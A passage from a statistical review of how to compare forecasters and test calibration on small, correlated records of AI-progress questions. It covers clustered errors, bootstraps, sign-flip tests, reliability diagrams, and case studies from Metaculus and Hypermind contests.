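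In small samples, intervals from ordinary standard errors, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap all had coverage that was too low. Only the Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Even with 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary interval also has zero width if a model gets every question right. Likewise, a forecaster who says 99% twenty times and is right every time has twenty identical Brier scores and a standard error of zero.

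The comparison favored the Bayesian model more than real data would, because the simulated data came from the same model and prior distribution that the Bayesian calculation used, so it should have had good coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data from other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. Their clustered formula omitted the G/(G − 1) correction and used the normal distribution instead of a t distribution, and they did not test stronger methods such as CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. The study therefore shows that uncorrected clustered standard errors are unreliable in small samples, but does not establish whether the problem remains after correction.

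Their model is also designed for answers marked right or wrong. Paired Brier differences need a different model, for instance one in which each cluster has its own lead, which varies around an overall lead. Four clusters provide little information about how much the leads vary, so the results depend heavily on the prior distribution. An analyst should report results for more than one prior.

### The corrections on a real leaderboard

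*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) applies several of these tools to leaderboards of time-series models, which predict how numbers such as electricity demand will change. The leaderboard with the most entries, GIFT-Eval, tests each model on 97 tasks and orders models by their average rank. The tasks come from only 28 data sets, so Sikder and Pillutla treated each data set as a cluster and used CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom.

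The 28 clusters provided only 11.4 to 17.1 degrees of freedom for comparisons among the top ten models. The study defined the leaderboard's resolution as the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, and estimated it at 6.8 places in average rank. The median gap between neighbors in the top ten was 0.91, and the gap between first and tenth was only 11.0. One of the nine pairs of neighbors differed significantly, and none did after correcting for the nine comparisons. Detecting the median gap would take about 48 times as many data sets.

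The study also measured how often each test finds a difference when there is none, using 4,000 simulated leaderboards with the same layout as GIFT-Eval and resamples of the real data sets.

| No true difference, 5% test | CR2 | Wild cluster bootstrap | t-test on data-set averages | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks independent | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Correlation of 0.1 within data sets | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
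| Correlation of 0.3 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5, very lopsided effects | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Real data, average ranks | 5.2% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Real data, average of log errors | 15.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 16.2% |

For the percentile bootstrap in the last column, a difference counted only if it appeared both when resampling tasks and when resampling whole data sets. Resampling tasks alone gave false positives 10% to 35% of the time.

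The last row matters most for forecasting records. When models were compared by the size of their errors instead of their ranks, CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap both produced about three times as many false positives as they should. In 28 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten models, one data set supplied more than half of the estimated variance. Ranks are bounded, which limits how much any one data set can dominate. Brier scores are also bounded, but log scores are not, so one confident miss can dominate a cluster. Sikder and Pillutla recommend publishing the largest share of the variance that any one source supplies, which is 69%, from benchmarks, in the example with forecasters A and B.

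The choice of clusters also mattered. Another leaderboard, BOOM, has 2,554 data series. If each series is its own cluster, all nine pairs of adjacent entries in the top ten differ significantly, but only five do if the series are grouped into 23 subject areas. No test on the scores can fully settle which grouping is right, because that depends on what a future set of tasks would look like.

### Bootstraps by question

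The simplest bootstrap draws individual questions with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Metaculus did this with its numeric and date questions in 2023.

A bootstrap comparing two forecasters should resample the differences between their scores on the same questions, because separate intervals for each forecaster can overlap even if one is slightly better on every question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) resamples paired differences to compare language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only the questions that both models in a pair answered.

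To get a p-value, the analyst also needs to know what would happen if there were no difference. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, follow a method from ForecastBench:

1. Calculate the paired difference on every question, and the average.
2. Subtract the average from every difference, so that the new differences average zero. This is *recentering*.
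3. Draw 10,000 samples from the recentered differences, each as large as the original set.
4. Find the share of samples with an average at least as far from zero as the real one.

On one set of ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.0753 and superforecasters 0.0740, with a p-value of 0.43. A survey of the public scored 0.1035, worse than the superforecasters with a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI's o3 scored even worse, at 0.1096, but its p-value was higher, at 0.03, so the gap between its score and the superforecasters' must have varied more from question to question. It had the better score on 64% of the questions but did worse overall because its misses were large.

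Drawing questions one by one treats them as independent, and the report makes no allowance for clusters. Its own benchmark of 1,610 prediction-market questions may also count the same outcome more than once, because the procedure for building it lists up to five forecasting dates for each market. The system scored 0.126 on this benchmark against the market's 0.111, with a p-value of 0.057. Allowing for clusters would probably raise the p-value.

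A bootstrap that resamples questions works poorly with small samples even if the questions are independent. It treats the sample's spread as the true spread, without the correction that a t-test gets from the t distribution's wider tails. In the example with forecasters A and B, an ordinary t-test gives a misleadingly low p-value of 0.04, and the recentered bootstrap gives an even lower one of about 0.01.

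### Bootstraps by cluster

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of individual questions. If a cluster is drawn twice, all its questions appear twice, which preserves the correlation within it. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used a version of this to test a method for making an AI's forecasts on related questions logically consistent. For each original question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite, and kept each group together when resampling.

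They also *stratified* the bootstrap, drawing separately from the 243 prediction-market questions and the 1,344 data-set questions, so every sample had the same mix as the original. Because the two groups had equal weight in the average, a market question counted about 5.5 times as much as a data-set question.

The method improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (p = 0.0012). The Brier score covered only the original questions, and the generated questions were used only to measure consistency. Keeping families together therefore did not affect the p-value for accuracy, which was calculated as if the 1,587 original questions were independent. If many of them come from the same few databases, the real uncertainty is larger.

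With few clusters, a cluster bootstrap distribution can mainly show how often one cluster was drawn. In the example, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways of drawing four clusters, and 32% of them leave out the benchmark questions entirely, which puts A's lead between −1 and 1. The lead is between 1.2 and 3.0 if the benchmark cluster is drawn once, and at least 4.6 if it is drawn three times. The number of questions also varies between draws, from 8 to 16. MacKinnon and colleagues say that a distribution with more than one peak is a warning sign, and that this type of bootstrap can give far too many false positives or far too few.

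### Metaculus's weighted t-test

Metaculus used question weights and two tests that incorporate them in its 2024 comparison of bots and professional forecasters, rather than clustered standard errors or a cluster bootstrap.

The weighted t-test divides the weighted average of the paired scores by its standard error, which is the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. It compares the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the total weight minus one. A bot that had answered every question so far had a total weight of 47.

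The weighted bootstrap draws questions with probabilities proportional to their weights. It draws as many questions as the total weight, which would be 47 here, and weights all the drawn questions equally.

| Bot | Weighted t-test, 95% interval | Weighted bootstrap, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked bot against the professionals | −14 to 28 | −8 to 20 |
| Bot with a total weight of 5 | −115 to 130 | −4 to 10 |

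Metaculus had worried that the t-test would find too many significant differences, because the scores had outliers and fatter tails than a normal distribution. It expected the bootstrap to find fewer, but the bootstrap found nine bots significantly worse than the professionals and the t-test found eight. Metaculus also noticed that if a bot has only five scores and all are positive, every bootstrap sample will have a positive total. It therefore chose the t-test as its standard method.

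That was a sensible choice, although the gaps in the table are larger than theory can explain. Both methods have the same underlying variance, according to Metaculus's descriptions. The t-test's interval should be only about 4% wider with a total weight of 47, and less than twice as wide with five equally weighted scores. The published intervals are about 50% wider and 17 times wider, respectively. Outliers could explain some of this, but probably not most of it, so the two calculations may have differed in some other way.

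A weighted t-test can't detect that its weights are wrong. In the example with forecasters A and B, Metaculus's formula gives the twelve questions a total weight of 5.9. The weighted t-test then has a standard error of about 1.3, which is between the ordinary 0.91 and the clustered 1.78. The clustered standard error is larger because it is estimated from the data, where the benchmark scores are more alike than the formula assumes. When there are too few clusters for a usable estimate, fixed weights are better because they are stable, even though they are a guess.

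### The limit on sign-flip tests

The wild cluster bootstrap assigns each cluster a random sign. With few clusters, it is easy to try every combination of signs instead, which makes an exact *sign-flip test*. If swapping the two forecasters' names within any cluster would not change the probabilities of the results, then every pattern of signs is equally likely, and the real result is one of 2ᴳ possibilities, where G is the number of clusters. Sikder and Pillutla prove that the test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for any number of clusters of any size.

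In the example, the four cluster sums are 24, −3, 3 and 2, so A's total lead is 26. There are 16 ways to assign signs to these sums. Four of them give a total of 26 or more and another four give −26 or less, so the p-value is 8/16 = 0.5. A total of 26 is unremarkable because the total depends mostly on the sign of the benchmark cluster's sum.

The number of sign patterns also limits how small the p-value can be. The result is most extreme when the same forecaster leads in every cluster, and reversing all the signs gives an equally extreme result. With G clusters, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ᴳ.

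| Clusters | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 0.001 |

With fewer than six clusters, a sign-flip test cannot be significant at the 5% level, however large the lead and however many questions there are. With exactly six, it can be significant only if one forecaster leads in every cluster. Comparing every pair among ten forecasters means 45 comparisons, and a standard correction then requires a p-value of about 0.001 for the strongest one, which takes at least 11 clusters.

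MacKinnon and colleagues describe getting around the shortage of patterns by multiplying each cluster by a value drawn at random from six, instead of by 1 or −1. Four clusters then have 1,296 patterns rather than 16. This gives finer p-values but loses the guarantee, because the proof applies only to sign flips.

The guarantee also requires the forecasters to be interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than being equally good on average. Suppose A usually beats B by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, so that they are equal in the long run. If a small record includes none of the big losses, A will lead in nearly every cluster, and the test may find a difference that doesn't exist. Sikder and Pillutla found false-positive rates of 8.5% to 17.5% for sign-flip tests on GIFT-Eval's data-set averages when they compared the sizes of errors. A test that used the ranks of those averages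 had a much lower rate, 5.6%, but it checks something different, whether the typical data set favors one model.

Here are the results of all the methods for forecasters A and B.

| Method | 95% interval for A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap by question | 0.5 to 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Weighted t-test | about −1 to 5 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Bootstrap by cluster | −0.5 to 5.0 | 0.20 |
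| Clustered standard error, 3 degrees of freedom | −3.5 to 7.8 | 0.31 |
| CR2, 2.8 degrees of freedom | −4.0 to 8.3 | 0.33 |
| t-test on the four cluster averages | −3.0 to 6.5 | 0.33 |
| Sign-flip test | no limits | 0.50 |

With four clusters, the sign-flip test can't rule out any value at the 5% level, so it gives no confidence limits. The t-based methods give limits by assuming that the cluster totals are roughly normal, but four totals are far too few to check that assumption.

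Real forecasting records about AI often have the same problem. The AI Digest questions form four clusters under the grouping above, so a forecaster who won in every cluster would have a p-value of 0.125. If the pace of AI drove all four of the persuasion tournament's AI results, they form a single cluster, and the smallest possible p-value is 1. The likelihood ratios for those results could still favor the experts, but only because the calculation assumed a value for the correlation.

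## Testing whether forecasts are calibrated

A calibration test can be run on a single forecaster, but it needs many separate outcomes, and nearly all standard tests assume that those outcomes are independent.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and plots one point per bin. A calibrated forecaster's points should lie near the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above it at low probabilities and below it at high ones.

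The choice of bins can greatly change a calibration diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got three drastically different diagrams. Metaculus's 2023 record had only 64 yes/no questions about AI, so ten bins would hold an average of 6.4 questions each.

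Their alternative derives the bins from the data, assuming only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as those with lower forecasts. In an example with eight questions, the forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the events forecast at 20%, 60%, 80% and 90% happen.

1. Sort the questions by forecast and write 1 for each event that happened and 0 for each that didn't.
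2. Look for neighbors in the wrong order. The 20% event happened and the 30% event didn't, so merge them into a bin with a frequency of 1/2.
3. The 40% event didn't happen, and 0 is lower than 1/2, so it joins the same bin, which now has a frequency of 1/3.
4. The 60% and 70% events are also in the wrong order, so they form a bin with a frequency of 1/2.

The frequencies are now 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which never decrease, so the merging stops. Two analysts who apply this method to the same data will always get the same diagram. But each bin here contains only one to three questions, and no binning rule can make up for so few questions.

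### Consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will stray from the diagonal by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed *consistency bars* to show how far. The analyst simulates an outcome for every question using the forecast as its probability, recalculates the frequency in each bin, and repeats this many times. The bar covers the range containing most of the simulated frequencies. Metaculus used the same idea in 2023 to estimate the average score a calibrated crowd would get.

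If a bin contains ten calibrated forecasts of 80% on independent events, between six and ten of the events will happen about 97% of the time. An observed frequency anywhere from 60% to 100% is therefore consistent with calibration, and a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time in the long run will usually land in that range.

A *confidence band* looks similar to consistency bars, but it surrounds the observed frequencies and covers plausible values of the true frequencies. Consistency bars surround the diagonal and are calculated on the assumption that the forecaster is calibrated.

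Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan warn that both assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases. With the illustrative latent correlation of 0.3 used earlier for the pace of AI, the chance that five or fewer of the ten events happen rises from 3% to about 12%. A result that looks like clear miscalibration on the usual diagram would then be fairly common.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, measured how correlation affects calibration checks for wind forecasts, where an error in one hour tends to continue into the next. They simulated series of 400 perfectly calibrated forecasts with two patterns of correlation. Bars meant to contain the observed frequency 90% of the time did so only 45% to 67% of the time when calculated as if the forecasts were independent. Bars calculated using the correlation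 estimated from the series itself did so 83% to 91% of the time.

One study's real data on wind power in Denmark included two sets of 600 forecasts and one of 800. The set of 800 had the widest bars because its errors were the most strongly correlated. An analyst of AI forecasts can't use the study's correction because it needs a long, regular series of outcomes.

### Observed against expected

The simplest calibration test compares the number of events that happened, O, with the number the forecaster expected, E, which is the sum of the probabilities. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a study that applies nine calibration tests to medical forecasts, gives the formula:

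z = (O − E) / √( Σ p(1 − p) )

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count if the outcomes are independent. If z is above about 2 or below about −2, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

A forecaster can pass this test with bad probabilities if the errors cancel. Someone who gives 90% to half the events and 10% to the other half expects half of all the events to happen. If the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, about half still will.

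### Spiegelhalter's z

Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, added up the Brier score's luck terms for all the questions and divided the total by its standard deviation:

z = Σ (o − p)(1 − 2p) / √( Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p) )

A positive z means the score was worse than a calibrated forecaster would expect, and a negative z means it was better. Confident forecasts get the most weight, and a forecast of 50% gets none. The table applies both tests to four invented records of 64 questions.

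| Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed against expected, z | Spiegelhalter's z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 64 | 45 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| 90% on 32, 10% on 32 | 22 and 10 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 50% on all 64 | 48 | 4.0 | undefined |
| 80% on 32, 20% on 32 | 30 and 12 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

The last row shows the results a calibrated forecaster should expect if AI progress is one standard deviation faster than expected and the latent correlation is 0.3. Too many events happen in both halves, but the effects on the Brier score largely cancel, so the result of Spiegelhalter's test changes little. The effects don't cancel for a forecaster who gives 20% to everything, and for that forecaster the two tests are equivalent.

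The documentation for the *brier* command in the statistics package Stata includes a real example in which a pundit forecast 20 basketball games. The pundit was probably too pessimistic, giving the team an average probability of 48% when it won 65% of the games. The observed-against-expected test, calculated from the published averages, gives a z of about 1.7. Spiegelhalter's z was −0.63, far from significant, because the Brier score was only slightly better than the forecasts implied.

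*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that when researchers deliberately distorted a calibrated classifier, Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of the distortion than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares observed and expected counts bin by bin.

### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration fits a line that converts the forecaster's probabilities into better ones:

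log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a = 0 and a slope b = 1. If b is below 1, the forecaster was overconfident, as in the second row of the table, where b is about 0.4. If b is above 1, the forecasts were too close to 50%. The intercept reflects a general tendency to expect too many or too few events.

The test compares the outcomes' probability under the fitted line with their probability under a = 0 and b = 1. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual outcomes to get the probability of the whole record, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) adds that the test detects only errors that follow a straight line on this scale, so it can miss errors that change direction between low, middling and high probabilities.

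### Where outcomes fall in a forecast distribution

For a numeric or date question, the analyst can find the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which the outcome fell. If the median forecast for a benchmark score was 60% and the actual score was 60%, the outcome fell at the 50th percentile. Statisticians call this percentile the *probability integral transform*. For a calibrated forecaster, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions.

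If the outcomes' percentiles within the forecast distributions cluster near both 0 and 100, the distributions were too narrow. If they cluster near 50, the distributions were too wide. If they tend toward 100, the forecasts were too low.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proved that if a forecaster always gives the correct distribution for the next value in a series, the percentiles where the actual values fall in those distributions are evenly spread and independent. Standard tests check both properties at once, so a failed test doesn't show which property is missing. They recommended plotting a histogram of the percentiles and separately checking whether successive percentiles are correlated.

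The proof covers forecasts made one step ahead, where each outcome is known before the next forecast. But many AI questions are open at once. A forecaster can give the correct distribution for each of ten benchmarks a year ahead and still see all ten results land above the 80th percentile because one release improved them all. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) develops tests for forecasts made several steps ahead, where ordinary sequential tests can break down even if the forecasts are calibrated.

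Percentiles can also look evenly spread when every forecast is wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) analyzes a forecaster who hands each question at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centered correctly but 30% too wide. Over 10,000 simulated questions, the histogram of the pooled percentiles is almost perfectly flat.

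### Why passing a test does not establish calibration

A calibration test assumes that the forecaster is calibrated and looks for evidence against this. A small record may provide little evidence either way. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to 64 independent events whose true probability is 70%. The observed-against-expected test will detect the error a little less than half the time. If the events instead have a latent correlation of 0.3 and the analyst corrects for it, the test will detect the error less than 10% of the time.

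*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied Spiegelhalter's test to several sets of forecasts about whether published findings would replicate. Of five sets covering the same 18 economics experiments, the test rejected calibration for two at the 5% level. One of the three that passed had a worse Brier score than a forecaster who gave every experiment the overall replication rate.

To show that forecasts are calibrated, an analyst has to assume they are miscalibrated until the data rule out all but a small error. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, do this with a confidence band around the *calibration curve*, the true frequency of events at each forecast probability. They call the band honest because it contains the whole curve at least 95% of the time at any sample size. The analyst chooses a tolerance,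 such as five percentage points, and concludes that the forecasts are calibrated within that tolerance only if the entire band stays that close to the diagonal.

The band uses the same assumption as the merged bins, that the curve never goes down. The number of events in a stretch of neighboring forecasts then limits how high the curve can be at the lower end of the stretch and how low it can be at the upper end. The method calculates these limits for every possible stretch and keeps the tightest ones. There are so many limits that each has to be very cautious.

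The method works well with a lot of data. It was applied to a model's predictions of the risk of low birth weight for one million births the model had not seen. Where the model predicted 5%, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the same model with a p-value of almost zero, because with a million births it detects errors too small to matter.

The band needs at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow. With 64 different forecasts, there are 2,080 stretches. If 16 of the 20 events in one stretch happened, we can conclude only that events at its upper end have a probability of at least 32%. The band also assumes independent outcomes, so it would be too narrow for related AI questions. No existing record of AI forecasts comes close to establishing calibration this way.

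### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting site, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The first results were due on June 30, 2022. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and the prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000 over four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
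|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A calibrated forecaster's 90% interval misses one time in ten. If the four misses are independent, the probability of at least two is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052

If the forecasts for the four benchmarks always miss together, the probability of at least two misses is 0.10. Partial dependence can make it higher. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, while the other two measure computer vision. If the forecasts within each pair always miss together but the pairs are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This grouping fits the results better, since both language forecasts missed and neither vision forecast did.

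The contest therefore had perhaps two or three separate drivers, and the misses may have come from just one of them. The MATH result also depended on the release date of one model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Its developers released the result on the day the question resolved. If they had waited another day, the question would have resolved below the forecast.

The forecasters may also have been less overconfident than their intervals suggest. Hypermind limited how wide some distributions could be, so some forecasters may have been unable to express their full uncertainty.

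The second round provides a better test, because by then everyone had seen the first. Hypermind's new forecasts closed in August 2022 for results due on June 30, 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% was within the predicted range, but the MMLU result of 86.4% was again far above its range. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results landed at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He described himself and the Metaculus crowd, whose forecasts were similar, as well calibrated. Two questions are weak evidence for that, as he acknowledged. A calibrated forecaster has a one in four chance that two independent results will both land in the middle half of the predicted distributions, and a forecaster whose distributions are too wide has a higher chance.

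### Dillon's 2021 count

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities, examined 259 AI questions on Metaculus. He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

Of the 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. Any tally taken before the deadlines would show mostly early resolutions, even for a calibrated crowd. Dillon therefore checked how likely the crowd had thought each of the 41 questions was to have resolved by the time of the tally.

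| Forecast probability of having resolved | Questions | Had resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The last row is hard to use, because some of its 30 forecasts were probably below 1% and others close to 25%. For the other 11 questions, the midpoints of the ranges give an expected count of

5 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.375 ≈ 7.1

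Only four of the questions had resolved. The standard deviation is 1.4 if the questions are independent, so z is −2.2, which suggests that the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, and z shrinks to −1.3.

Other reasonable choices matter as much as the correlation. Commenters argued that one of the unresolved questions in the top row should have resolved. The forecasts may also have been near the bottom of their ranges.

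| How the 11 questions are counted | Expected | Resolved | z if independent | z if correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 7.1 | 4 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Midpoints, with the disputed question resolved | 7.1 | 5 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Lowest value in each range | 5.8 | 4 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

The normal approximation behind z is also rough for so few questions. Using the midpoints and assuming independence, the exact chance of four or fewer resolving is 3%. Delays in resolving questions could explain part of the shortfall too. One person who had written many of the site's AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he hadn't.

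The yes/no questions gave a similar result. On 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a deadline, the crowd expected 17.5 to occur and 11 did. Dillon put the probability of 11 or fewer at 2.5% if the outcomes were independent, but warned that they probably weren't. A correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes would triple the variance of the count and reduce z from about −2.2 to −1.3. The crowd's Brier score on its yes/no forecasts was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that Dillon calculated for a perfectly calibrated crowd, so Spiegelhalter's test would not have detected miscalibration.

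All these questions were judged at the same time, so a slow stretch for AI would have affected most of them. The two counts are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. If the 11 date questions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they are equivalent to fewer than four independent questions.

Dillon's result for numeric questions is more robust. Only two of the 16 answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions are independent, the chance of two or fewer is 0.2%. AI progress being generally faster or slower than expected is a poor explanation, because eight answers were on the fast side and eight on the slow side. Even if the answers have a latent correlation of 0.3, the correlation between whether one lands outside the middle half and whether another does is only about 0.03. The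 result is then about 2.5 standard deviations from what a calibrated crowd would expect, instead of 3, so the crowd was probably overconfident about these numbers.

### Prieto's 2023 analysis

In his June 2023 analysis of Metaculus's AI progress tournament, Javier Prieto calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. He reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress. The pooled percentiles were evenly spread, with no sign of bias.

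When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but not by a statistically significant amount. A regression comparing each of the other three categories with benchmarks gave p-values below 0.01. This resembles the example of the three students, where errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

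Those p-values treat each question as an independent test, but a few shared factors drove the outcomes in each category. Prieto traced the biggest misses on computing to a spike in graphics chip prices, likely caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the benchmark questions also covered a single period in AI history.

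If the tournament's 69 resolved questions were split evenly, each category would have about 17. If each category had its own shared driver with a latent correlation of 0.3, its percentiles would have a correlation of about 0.29, and the standard error of their average would be 2.4 times larger than under independence. A p-value of 0.01 for a difference between two categories would then become nearly 0.3. When a Metaculus employee asked in a comment under the analysis how likely the bias was to be a statistical artifact, Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but that forecasters may have learned from it.

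Prieto also ran a logistic recalibration on 23 yes/no questions from an earlier tournament, held in late 2019 and early 2020. He reported the inverse of the slope, 0.483, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 1.001. The slope is therefore about 2.1, which means the forecasts were too close to 50%. If the intercept is zero, events that forecasters called 60% likely happened about 70% of the time.

The interval barely includes 1, the value for a calibrated forecaster, so Prieto called the evidence of underconfidence very weak. The evidence is even weaker if the questions were related, because a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of the 23 questions would make the interval about 45% wider.

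| Record | Apparent error | Likely drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2022 | Too slow on two of four benchmarks | Language models, and one or two in computer vision |
| Dillon's date and yes/no questions, 2021 | Expected too much | Mostly the pace of AI up to mid-2021 |
| Dillon's numeric questions, 2021 | Distributions too narrow | Several, since errors went both ways |
| Prieto's categories, 2023 | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing and papers | Perhaps one per category |

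### How one shock makes a calibrated forecaster look biased

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 20% to each of 64 events that faster AI progress makes more likely, and the events have a latent correlation of 0.3. On average, 12.8 of them will happen. If AI progress is one standard deviation faster than expected, about 23 will happen. The observed-against-expected test then gives a z of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001, and the reliability diagram shows a point at 36% where the forecaster said 20%.

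The forecasts were calibrated. The 20% was an average over slow, normal and fast periods, and the test covered only one of them. In this example, a test that should reject a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time will do so more than half the time. The forecaster will appear too pessimistic about AI in fast periods and too optimistic in slow ones. Adding questions makes this worse, because it shrinks the assumed standard error but not the actual one.

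A biased forecaster could use the same argument to excuse any miss. But a miss is still some evidence of bias, because a biased forecaster is more likely to miss in that direction. For example, a biased forecaster might expect AI to move one standard deviation slower than it does on average. If AI moves one standard deviation faster than a forecaster expected, that result is 1.6 times as likely if the forecaster has this bias as it is if the forecaster is calibrated. This is weak evidence, and the ratio stays at 1.6 whether the period contains ten questions or a thousand.

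The evidence adds up over separate periods. If the same thing happens in a second period, the ratio is 2.7, and after a third it is 4.5. A single surprise of two standard deviations also gives a ratio of 4.5. At that ratio, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would be about 82% sure that the forecaster was biased.

Repeated misses count as separate evidence only if the periods are separate and the forecaster had a chance to learn from the earlier results. Hypermind's crowd underestimated MMLU scores for 2023 after seeing them beat its forecast in 2022, so the first surprise can't account for the second miss. By contrast, the benchmark questions in Prieto's analysis covered some of the same months as Steinhardt's contest, so the two records partly reflect the same surprise.

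The direction of the errors has also changed. In 2021, Dillon found weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd overestimated AI progress, but by 2023 the complaint was that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. A calibrated crowd could have produced both results if progress was slow in the first period and fast in the second.

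## Comparing forecasters within one period and across several

Suppose one forecaster expects fast AI progress and another expects slow progress. If progress is fast that year, the first will score better on most of the year's questions, and adding more questions about the same year will only make the lead look more reliable. The score alone can't show whether the first forecaster understood AI better or happened to expect the right pace. Any comparison within a single *period*, a stretch of time in which the same shocks affect all the questions, has this problem.

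### Betting on the main event

Paleka and colleagues reduce the problem to coin flips. Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. If it landed heads, every later flip has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it landed tails, a 1/3 chance. The forecasters must give a probability of heads for each later flip without seeing any of them. The correct answer is 50%, because the hidden coin is equally likely to have landed either way.

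| Forecast for every flip | Log score per flip if the hidden coin landed heads | If it landed tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average (higher is better) but comes second in both columns, because they win only if between 41.5% and 58.5% of the flips land heads. That happens in 14% of contests with ten flips and in about 4% of contests with a hundred, so adding questions makes the best forecaster less likely to win.

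Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning." The winner also preferred answers that few competitors had given. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen showed in a 2021 paper, which Paleka and colleagues cite, that contests reward such tactics even when the outcomes are unrelated to each other.

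This can happen even when forecasters aren't gaming the contest, because someone who sincerely believes that AI is about to speed up will give the same answers as someone who is betting on it to win the contest. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models make such bets, since the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

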